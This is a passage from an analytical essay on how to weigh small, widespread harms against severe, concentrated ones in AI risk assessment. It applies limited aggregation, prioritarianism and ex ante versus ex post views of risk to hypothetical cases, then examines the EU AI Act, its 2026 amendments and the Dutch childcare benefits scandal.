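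In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still defends the idea of justifying actions to each person, but he now finds "some serious problems" in his original formulation. He emphasises that a person's complaint can depend on more than one act, because trivial effects can add up within one life and because people have strong reason to want security against certain kinds of treatment. For Case A, the assessor should therefore ask what each user loses from all the assistant's errors together. For Case B, even families the model never flags have some complaint, since they cannot rely on their benefits.

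### Claims that count only when they are relevant

*On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Frances Kamm with the first outline of limited aggregation. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm imagined a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. She argued that the sore throat should not decide who lives, although a more serious injury might.

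Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed this idea into a rule called *Aggregate Relevant Claims*. An assessor can apply it in five steps:

1. List everyone who has something at stake. Each of them has a *claim* to help.
2. Find the claims that compete, meaning that no available option satisfies them all.
3. Rate each claim's strength. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
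4. Set aside any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The others are *relevant*.
5. Add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

Voorhoeve's test for whether a claim is "too weak" in step 4 resembles Taurek's question about what David may do for himself. A claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, comparing only those two. For example, a person may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would make them paraplegic, so paraplegia counts against death. Sore throats do not count against death, however many there are, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

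This test also suggests a cut-off for the point scale. Most people would probably think a family may keep its home even if selling it would pay for an operation to save a stranger's life. If so, ruin should count as relevant to death, and on the point scale ruin is a fiftieth as bad. The calculations below therefore exclude any claim less than a fiftieth as strong as its strongest competitor. Voorhoeve's test does not require a fixed ratio, and a reader with different intuitions could choose another.

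In a choice between Cases A and B, the strongest claim belongs to a ruined family and is worth 20,000 points. Any competing claim below 400 points does not count, including each user's claim of 1 point, so the families come first even if the assistant has 150 billion users. In the choice between the agency's two models, every claim counts, so 2,000 families outweigh 200.

Another version of limited aggregation uses an absolute threshold instead of comparing claims with one another. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) describes a Dutch health-spending policy that works roughly this way. The policy measures health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of full health. An illness that deprives a patient of less than 0.1 QALY a year has no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. For an illness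 above that threshold, the Dutch health institute accepts treatments that cost up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY, depending on its severity.

### Extra weight for the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the main rival for people who care about the worst off but want to keep adding. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by this total:

Moral value = Σᵢ f(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is person i's level of well-being. The function f rises with well-being, but more and more slowly, so a point matters more to someone who has few points. For a person at level w, a loss of L points reduces the total by f(w) − f(w − L).

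Suppose that f is the square root, that everyone starts with 1,000,000 points, and that death takes a person to zero. A death then reduces the total by 1,000 and a 1-point loss reduces it by about 0.0005, so about two million 1-point losses match a death, twice as many as under plain addition. A different function would change the number, but some finite number of tiny losses would always match a death unless the function made death infinitely bad.

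Families on benefits probably start lower. If they start at 250,000 points, each ruined family reduces the total by about 20.4, and Case B reduces it by about 40,800. The assistant's errors in Case A reduce it by about 75,000. The extra weight doubles Case B's size relative to Case A, but Case A still comes first.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve give a medical example of the same result. Each patient with a mild ailment loses a thousandth of a QALY every year from age 20 to 80. If these losses are simply added up, 1,000 cases count as much as the death of a healthy 20-year-old. A Norwegian committee proposed giving three times as much weight to people with large health burdens as to people with small ones, which would raise the number to 3,000.

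One can avoid this by giving the worst-off person absolute priority, a principle called *leximin*. But leximin also requires saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia. Limited aggregation falls between these views, but it may not be consistent.

### What the public chooses

Defenders of limited aggregation often claim that it fits common sense. Luptakova and Voorhoeve tested this claim on 389 people, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal disorder. In one question, the other would cure a nail disease that caused minor discomfort. In a separate question, it would cure paraplegia.

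Participants first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder were then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to be an equally good choice, and could answer that no number would be large enough. 71% gave that answer when the other programme cured the nail disease, compared with 13% when it cured paraplegia.

| Pattern of answers | Share of participants |
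|---|---|
| Enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the deaths, but no number of nail cases could (limited aggregation) | 33% |
| Enough cases of either could outweigh the deaths (full aggregation) | 12% |
| No number of either could outweigh the deaths (leximin) | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

The last and most surprising group most often gave equal priority to curing equal numbers of people whose conditions differed in severity. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some of its members may hold a view like Taurek's, since a person might be entitled to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life. Limited aggregation was the most common of the three recognised views, but two-thirds of participants did not follow it. Its share falls to 25% under a broader definition of the equal-priority answers.

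Luptakova and Voorhoeve also review earlier studies with a similar pattern. Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked 42 students how many people cured of a lesser illness would equal the benefit of saving ten lives. For a cyst that caused occasional minor pain, 40.5% said no number would, compared with 4.8% for a benign tumour that caused debilitating headaches. Damschroder and colleagues (2007) surveyed 827 Americans and found that 40% would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% would always choose the ten when the alternative was curing paraplegia.

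These answers could reflect people's difficulty imagining large numbers rather than limited aggregation. A billion nail cases may feel hardly worse than a million. The UK survey can't rule this out, because it included only two comparisons and no discussion among participants. It also concerned whom to help, whereas the agency in Case B causes the harm itself. That difference probably makes people more protective of the few, but the survey did not test this.

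Evidence on prioritarian weights is mixed too. In *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?*, participants slightly favoured the better-off patients when both groups would gain the same amount of health. A survey by the research organisation OHE, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, found that the public wants to prioritise severe illness. The public would start at a much lower level of severity than NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service.

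### Chains, extra options and combined decisions

Critics think this popular view is incoherent. Norcross's chain of gradually worsening injuries is an obvious challenge, because each injury is close in severity to the next. But a defender can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. Each injury can be comparable to the next without the first being comparable to the last, just as neighboring paint samples can look alike in a row that runs from red to yellow.

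Three groups on the point scale illustrate a drawback of this reply. One person will die, 100 families will each lose 20,000 points, or 10,000 people will each lose 500 points.

- Between the death and the families, an assessor should help the families, by 2 million points to 1 million.
- Between the families and the 10,000 people, the assessor should help the 10,000, by 5 million points to 2 million.
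- Between the death and the 10,000 people, the assessor should prevent the death, because a 500-point claim is irrelevant to it.

The choices form a cycle. If all three groups need help, the possible death makes the 500-point claims irrelevant, and the assessor should help the families. If someone else then rescues the dying person, the assessor should help the 10,000 instead, so removing an option that the assessor was never going to choose changes the decision. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, identifies two problems with this cycle and argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails.

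A defender can reply that the rule concerns what people owe one another, which can depend on who else needs help. On this view, the 10,000 people have no complaint about giving way to someone who will die, but once that person is safe, the claims of the 10,000 should be considered again. This reply has some force, but the 10,000 people would be right to find it odd that a stranger's rescue had moved them ahead of the families.

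In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) raises a further problem about groups with both strong and weak claims. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the assessor compares each claim with the strongest opposing claim. In the example below, saving 60 families from ruin at first takes priority over preventing one death. Then people with smaller losses join both sides.

| | Prevent one death | Save 60 families |
|---|---|---|
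| Original total | 1,000,000 points | 1,200,000 points |
| People who join | 500, losing 500 points each | 10,000, losing 600 points each |
| Are their claims relevant? | Yes, compared with a family's ruin | No, compared with a death |
| New total | 1,250,000 points | 1,200,000 points |

Preventing the death now wins, even though more people with larger losses joined the families. The assessor could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side, so that neither set of newcomers counts. But then combining two decisions can reverse both. Suppose 60 families (1.2 million points) outweigh one death (1 million) in one decision, and 2,400 people losing 500 points each (1.2 million) outweigh 50 families (1 million) in another. If the assessor has to choose between protecting both winning groups and protecting both losing groups, the 500-point claims no longer count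 because a death is at stake, and the groups that lost separately now win by 2 million points to 1.2 million.

In *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, Hart (2025) denies that the problem is fatal. The reversal from combining decisions seems tolerable, since the interests of the 2,400 people now conflict with preventing a death, which they did not before. The result in the table is much harder to accept, because a 500-point loss counts on one side while a 600-point loss on the other does not.

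In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate. In a simplified case, a company can spare each of a million users a 2-point loss ($20), but only by giving that user a one-in-a-million chance of death, which counts as a 1-point loss. Each user would accept the exchange, so the company seems free to make it for every user in turn. On average, one user would then die so that a million could each avoid losing $20, which is the kind of trade limited aggregation was meant to rule out.

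Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the challenge does not depend on risk, because the same conflict arises when every outcome is certain. Wu argues that limited aggregation actually contradicts a set of principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that those principles have problems of their own. A company that approves changes to a product one at a time therefore cannot assume that the whole series is acceptable.

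### Chances of harm and actual victims

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar observes that refusing to sacrifice a life to prevent headaches seems to fit common sense when people know exactly what will happen, but that people never have this certainty. An assessor therefore has to decide what a person's claim is when the harm is only possible. *Ex ante*, the claim is the person's loss multiplied by their own chance of suffering it. *Ex post*, the assessor looks at how badly off the eventual victims will be, even if nobody can identify them yet.

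In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks choosing it is permissible because it gives every child a better prospect. Nobody has to add up different children's losses, because the number of expected deaths already affects each child's chances.

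The verdict changes if doctors know which 1,000 children the vaccine will fail to protect, because those children then face certain death and have an overwhelming claim. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity. Another familiar objection is that these views could permit a lottery that selects a few people for deadly medical experiments, since everyone might benefit from it in advance. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, and once the lottery has picked someone, nobody could justify the experiment to that person.

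This answer matters for Case B, where each family faces only a small chance of ruin when the agency first switches on the model. Later, a caseworker must decide whether to stop a particular family's benefits without checking. Even if the small initial risk were acceptable, the agency would still have to justify that later decision to the family.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger argues that contractualists would find implications of the ex ante view very hard to accept, and that they should judge risky actions ex post. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If a family had no claim left against the agency beforehand because its risk was small, it is unclear what the agency would owe that family after the harm occurred.

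Steuwer proposes a third approach in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, which discounts claims only by objective risk and not by the assessor's ignorance. In Case B, the families' records may already determine the model's outputs. The agency can call ruin a 1-in-500 chance only because it has not checked those outputs, and for 2,000 families the objective risk of ruin may be close to 100%. Suikkanen's own solution keeps the ex post view but also counts the risks people have to live under.

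### Scoring the three cases

The table applies the one-fiftieth cut-off to each way of measuring claims. The ex ante figures for Case B are the average losses calculated earlier for all families and for minority families.

| How the assessor measures claims | Case A: each user | Case B: strongest claim | Case C: strongest claim | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, same risk for every family | 1 point | 40 points | 0.1 points | A, B, C |
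| Ex ante, minority families separately | 1 point | 300 points | 0.1 points | B, A, C |
| Ex post, discounted by the chance that anyone is harmed | 1 point | 20,000 points | 100 points | B, C, A |
| Ex post, without a discount | 1 point | 20,000 points | 1,000,000 points | C, B, A |

Case B ranks above Case A in every row except the one where the agency averages the risk over all families. In that row, each family's claim is only 40 points, so a user's 1-point claim becomes relevant and the claims of 150 million users together outweigh those of the families. An agency that never checked its error rates by group could therefore use limited aggregation to defend the same ranking as plain addition. Frick's own view avoids this result because it compares only the strongest individual claims, and 40 points is still more than 1.

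Case C comes last under both ex ante measures because nobody's claim exceeds a tenth of a point, which is a strange result for an attack that would kill 50,000 people. Ignoring probability altogether is no better. An assistant with 150 million users will probably give someone fatal advice eventually, so Case A would also involve a death, as would almost any other widely used product.

Discounting by the chance that anyone is harmed seems the most sensible of the four measures. It ranks the ruined families first, and Case C overtakes them only if the chance of an attack is more than eight times the original estimate, the same margin as under plain addition. But halving the chance of an attack can reverse the order of Cases C and A, and no assessor can estimate that chance to within a factor of two. At 1 in 10,000, each victim of the attack has a claim of 100 points, and no number of wrong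 fares can outweigh it. At 1 in 20,000, the claim is 50 points, a wrong fare just becomes relevant, and Case A ranks higher by 150 million points to 2.5 million.

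## How the EU AI Act combines the approaches

The EU AI Act combines these four approaches. Some parts resemble expected-harm assessment, others protect rights or set severity thresholds, and one depends largely on how widely a harm can spread. The same harm can therefore trigger strict duties under one article and none under another.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk in Article 3(2) as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition doesn't require anyone to multiply the two or add up losses across people, though an assessor could read it as expected harm. It also leaves open whether "severity" includes scope. Most of the Act's duties depend on narrower tests.

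| Provision | Main test | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, Article 5 | A listed practice, with significant harm required in two cases | Rights, partly with a severity threshold |
| Exemption from the high-risk list, Article 6(3) | No significant risk to health, safety or rights | Severity threshold |
| Additions to the high-risk list, Article 7 | A risk at least equal to that of a listed use | Mixed |
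| FRIA, Article 27 | Effects on the rights of particular groups | Rights |
| Serious incident, Article 3(49) | One death, or another listed harm | Severity threshold |
| Systemic risk, Article 3(65) | A significant impact that can spread at scale | Threshold based largely on scope |

### Which bans require significant harm

Article 5 originally banned eight practices, and only two of those bans require that the practice cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant" harm. The ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques covers significant harm to the person manipulated, to someone else or to a group. The ban on exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation mentions harm to that person or another person, but not to a group. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to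 attempt dangerous challenges.

Suppose a chatbot tricks a million people out of €20 each, a small loss for each person but €20 million in total. The ban on manipulation might apply because it mentions groups, but the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably would not. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the Act's lists, does not resolve this question. The Commission plans to monitor how member states interpret "significant" financial harm.

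The other six bans need no proof of significant harm:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling;
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

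The Commission says that Article 5 bans certain practices because they violate fundamental rights and EU values by their nature. This reasoning is close to a rights-based assessment, although several of the bans have exceptions.

The exceptions for live facial recognition make the number of people affected relevant again. Police may use it for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child. They must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm if they don't use it, and of the consequences for everyone's rights if they do. A search for one child may scan thousands of passers-by. The Act allows many small intrusions to prevent one grave harm, but it gives no formula for deciding how many are too many.

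In 2026, legislators added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A single victim is enough for the bans to apply. A general image generator can fall under them even if its developer never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer does not have to make the images impossible, so even these rights-based bans rely on a judgement about risk.

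### The high-risk list and its exemption

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things.

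Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or finances.

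The company that provides the system decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. This gives regulators some way to check the decision, but the company making it may want to avoid the high-risk requirements.

### Harm to many people or to one group

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the eleven criteria for comparing these risks, which include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them.

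One criterion covers both aggregate and concentrated harm, which the other approaches struggle to compare. The Commission must consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect multiple people or "disproportionately affect a particular group of persons". Because these are alternatives, a harm can count heavily without reaching many people. But the Act assigns no weights to the criteria, and the Commission claims some discretion in applying them.

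Another criterion is how easily the outcome can be reversed. The Commission may not treat adverse effects on health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This rule prevents the kind of averaging found in FRIAct, where an easy remedy offset the gravity of a wrongful loan refusal. The Commission must also consider the size and likelihood of the benefits to individuals, groups and society, so many small benefits could still count against listing a use.

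In the review, the Commission applied this test to AI cameras that detect traffic offences, which can affect a great many drivers. It decided that they did not pose a risk equivalent to the law-enforcement uses on the list, mainly because the consequences of an administrative offence are less intrusive than those of a criminal one. This looks somewhat like limited aggregation, since the comparison depended on how bad the consequences were for each person. However, the Commission did not rule out that slight harms could add up to an equivalent risk.

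### Impact assessments and serious incidents

Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using most systems on the Annex III list, these deployers must describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- which people and groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them;
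- how humans will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. Article 27 does not prescribe a scoring method or a level of harm at which the deployer must stop. Under Article 27 alone, an agency could identify a serious risk to a minority, describe it accurately and still deploy the system, though other law might forbid this.

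The definition of a *serious incident* in Article 3(49) has a much clearer threshold. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This threshold is far lower than the one in California's definition of a catastrophe, but the EU definition triggers a report after harm has happened, while California's helps determine which risks a company must prepare for.

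### What makes a risk systemic

The Act uses a different test for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model.

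This part of the Act is the most favourable to counting small losses, because it lets reach contribute to the impact and sets no minimum for harm per person, number of deaths or amount of money. The condition about capabilities is much harder for a diffuse harm to meet, because even a weak model can misquote a fare, and a more capable one will probably do so less often.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that level, based partly on how many users they have.

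### Four specified risks and an open list

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns this definition into a procedure. It is voluntary, although the duties it helps companies meet are not. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for this purpose, but the threshold of 50 deaths in that document does not come from the Act or the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, under which companies that sign must always assess four specified risks:

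- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It defines tiers of risk based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. This combines expected harm with capability thresholds, but the company chooses the tiers and there is no maximum probability. The estimate can also be a qualitative risk matrix, even though Cox proved that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

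Companies must also look for other systemic risks. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, threats to democracy and the concentration of power. They then decide which of these meet the definition of systemic risk. They analyse those risks in the same way, but can use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable.

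Rights groups had criticised an earlier draft of this arrangement. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that discrimination and privacy were on an optional list, although the Act's recitals mention both. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which capabilities had to cause the risk. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis".

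The final Code partly addresses these objections, since signatories must now consider such risks and explain their process to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. But a signatory can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic, and then the rest of the procedure does not apply. The narrow reading of the law is fair, since Article 3(65) requires a link to high-impact capabilities, but it gives a company little reason to examine an ordinary bias that a very popular model spreads to millions of decisions.

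The Code's reporting rules are broader. If a signatory's model leads to one person's death, the company must normally report it within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The deadlines probably reflect how quickly authorities need to respond rather than how severe each harm is.

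### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so many guides to the Act now give the wrong dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's review, published two months before the amendment, gives the old date for Annex III but notes that legislators might postpone it.

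| Rules | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Uses on the Annex III list, including the FRIA | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

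Sources also disagree about when authorities could start enforcing the original bans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, while the Commission gives 2 August 2026. This is probably because the Act's penalty provisions applied from the earlier date, but the powers of market surveillance authorities applied from the later one. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

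A system on the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus postponed the rules, so more systems can enter use in time to be exempt.

The other changes are smaller. A deployer can now reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment in its FRIA, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire to simplify the FRIA. Deployers may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, if they meet strict safeguards. This helps with the conflict between privacy and non-discrimination in Case B, the benefits-fraud model. But the Omnibus specifies that the new permission does not oblige deployers to check for bias, so an agency gains no new duty to measure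 its error rates by group.

### The three cases under the Act

These results assume that all three cases happen in the EU.

| | Case A: assistant's errors | Case B: benefits-fraud model | Case C: added chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely category | Transparency duties | High-risk | Systemic risk |
| Main duty | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Control the risks, ensure human oversight and complete a FRIA | Assess and reduce the risk |
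| When the duty applies | Since August 2026 | From December 2027, or August 2030 for some older systems | Since August 2025 |

Case A receives the least attention despite its 150 million users. A wrong fare is not manipulation, and an ordinary assistant is not on the Annex III list. The errors are probably not a serious incident either, because no user suffers serious harm to property, though one could argue that $1.5 billion in total losses is serious. The developer of the underlying model would have to consider "economic security" among its possible systemic risks, but it could reasonably conclude that misquoted fares are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

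Case B is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The Commission's review cites an algorithm that flagged people receiving housing benefits for fraud as an example of a harm that the list probably already covers, though some respondents to a Commission consultation thought the list should mention welfare benefits more explicitly. The agency could not use the exemption, because predicting fraud from a family's data is profiling. If the model used data from unrelated parts of the families' lives, the ban on social scoring might also apply.

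The agency would have to complete a FRIA, assign competent people to oversee the system, and explain the system's role in a decision against a family if the family asked. A discriminatory decision against one family could count as a serious incident. These protections are substantial, but the Act does not require a caseworker to check every accusation before benefits stop. The protections could also be delayed, because the high-risk duties need not apply until August 2030 if the agency starts using the model in November 2027 and its design does not change significantly. At 2,000 families a year, the model could ruin about 5,500 by then, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

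Case C is the most straightforward, because a biological attack is one of the Code's specified risks and the duties on new models already apply. The company must decide whether an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable and justify its answer to the AI Office. Another company could reach the opposite conclusion about the same probability without breaking any numerical rule.

The Act's most demanding duties therefore cover Cases B and C, and scope matters much less than it does under expected harm. Case C depends on scale, but the capability condition excludes most harms that are large only because a product is popular.

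### Criticism of the fixed lists

In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticised the original proposal for letting the Commission add high-risk uses only within areas already on the list. The final Act keeps this restriction. The Commission does not have to review the list of areas until August 2028.

One member state, for example, asked whether chatbots that offer emotional support should count as high-risk, and many respondents to the consultation raised similar concerns. The Commission found that most of these chatbots do not fit any listed use unless they also recognise emotions. Medical device law or the ban on manipulation may cover some of them, and the Commission promised to monitor the rest.

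Supporters of a fixed list can reply that companies need to know their duties in advance and that an open-ended test would burden many harmless systems. Most member states that took part in the review thought it was too early to change either list because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. Legislators can also act between reviews. The new ban on non-consensual sexual images closed a gap that the Commission had identified, but only after tools for making such images were widely used.

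The evidence the Commission uses may be a bigger problem than the lists. It examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 in an OECD database that relies mostly on media coverage. It selected about 30% for closer study, and a third of those, or roughly 380, fell within the high-risk areas. The Commission acknowledges that the data are incomplete. Such databases tend to miss diffuse harm, so if the Commission waits for reported incidents, it will probably be slower to list uses that cause this kind of harm.

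### Rights as a matter of product safety

The Act regulates high-risk AI much as the EU regulates lifts and toys. The provider identifies hazards, reduces them, judges the remaining risk acceptable and declares that the system meets the requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, no outside body has to check this before the system goes on sale.

Critics object to treating a right like a product feature with a tolerable failure rate. A lift manufacturer can reasonably accept a very small chance of a fault, but a family that loses its home to discrimination has a complaint however rarely the model makes that mistake. The objection resembles van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit's warning about merging risks with rights. It also applies to technical standards, because the engineers who draft them may decide how much bias is acceptable.

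The main reply is that the Act adds to human rights law and does not replace it. A court can find discrimination even if the provider followed every standard. The Act may also help the family prove its case, since equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain the system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. This is a good answer for families who go to court, but it is less helpful to those who never learn that a model flagged them. They depend on the provider and the agency having looked for the problem beforehand.

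### Harm to society as a whole

Smuha (2025) observes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, that AI can damage societal interests as well as individual ones. The high-risk rules are poorly suited to societal harm because the Commission has to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to add a use to Annex III, and a gradual loss of trust in public information may not clearly violate anyone's rights.

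For example, the Commission found a significant number of political disinformation incidents that belonged to the area of democratic processes but did not clearly match any listed use. It responded that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on political advertising and the AI Act's rules on labelling deepfakes already address part of the problem. Splitting the problem across several laws is sensible if the other laws work, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone is assessing the combined effect.

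Systemic risk is the only category in the table that mentions society as a whole, and it covers few companies. The chairs who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed the computing threshold, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. That focus would spare smaller developers a heavy burden, but a cheap model that is no longer among the most advanced may still have hundreds of millions of users, and its effects on society could more easily go unassessed.

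## Severe harm to small groups that catastrophe thresholds miss

The companies say that other policies cover harms below their catastrophe thresholds, and real cases test that claim better than invented ones. Dutch officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised pictures, and dozens of lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and other harm. None of these cases would count as a catastrophe under the companies' frameworks, so it matters whether anyone had assessed the danger beforehand and who had to act once it appeared.

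### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is the closest real counterpart to Case B, the benefits-fraud model. The official findings support only part of the common account that an algorithm accused innocent families.

The main source on the effects of the Dutch benefits office's risk classification model is the office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), hosted on the website of the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer). From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used the model to score applications for rent and childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the score as an estimate of how likely an application was to be inaccurate. Each month, staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model never decided a claim itself. New applicants waited for their money during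 the check, while people who had asked for a change kept receiving their old payment.

One of the model's inputs was nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory, and the office shut the model down for good that month. Removing nationality might not have solved the problem, because in 2022 an official analysis found that another indicator, labelled "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on a low income and without Dutch nationality. An input that stands in for a protected trait in this way is called a *proxy*.

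The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. About 67,000 applications were for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Applicants filed only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, so an office that measured its mistakes by complaints would have found few.

By early 2024, officials had recognised about 5,500 of the people the model selected as victims of the childcare scandal. A minister's letter to the Dutch parliament reports that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who applied for compensation by the end of 2025. Recognised victims received about €40,400 on average, and more than €1.7 billion in total (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims, of whom the model had selected about one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because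 officials counted the 5,500 before they had finished the assessments. Even so, most victims seem to have been harmed through other checks.

The 2024 study also compared how staff treated people after selection. Benefits staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 1,200 of its applications and 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors validated the design and results. The reviewers found no sign that the model's cases received harsher treatment. Of the childcare applicants the model selected, 221 did not fully answer a request for information, and the office sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it sent one to 14 of 197. When the office sent no reminder, it went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

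This is fairly good evidence that the procedure caused much of the harm and that the model selected who went through it. The model may also have been at fault, because the study did not assess whether its selections were justified. The evidence also casts doubt on the obvious remedy for Case B, which is to have a caseworker check each accusation. At the Dutch office, a person already decided every case, but under rules that the government later admitted it had applied too strictly. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) quotes a parliamentary inquiry's conclusion that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

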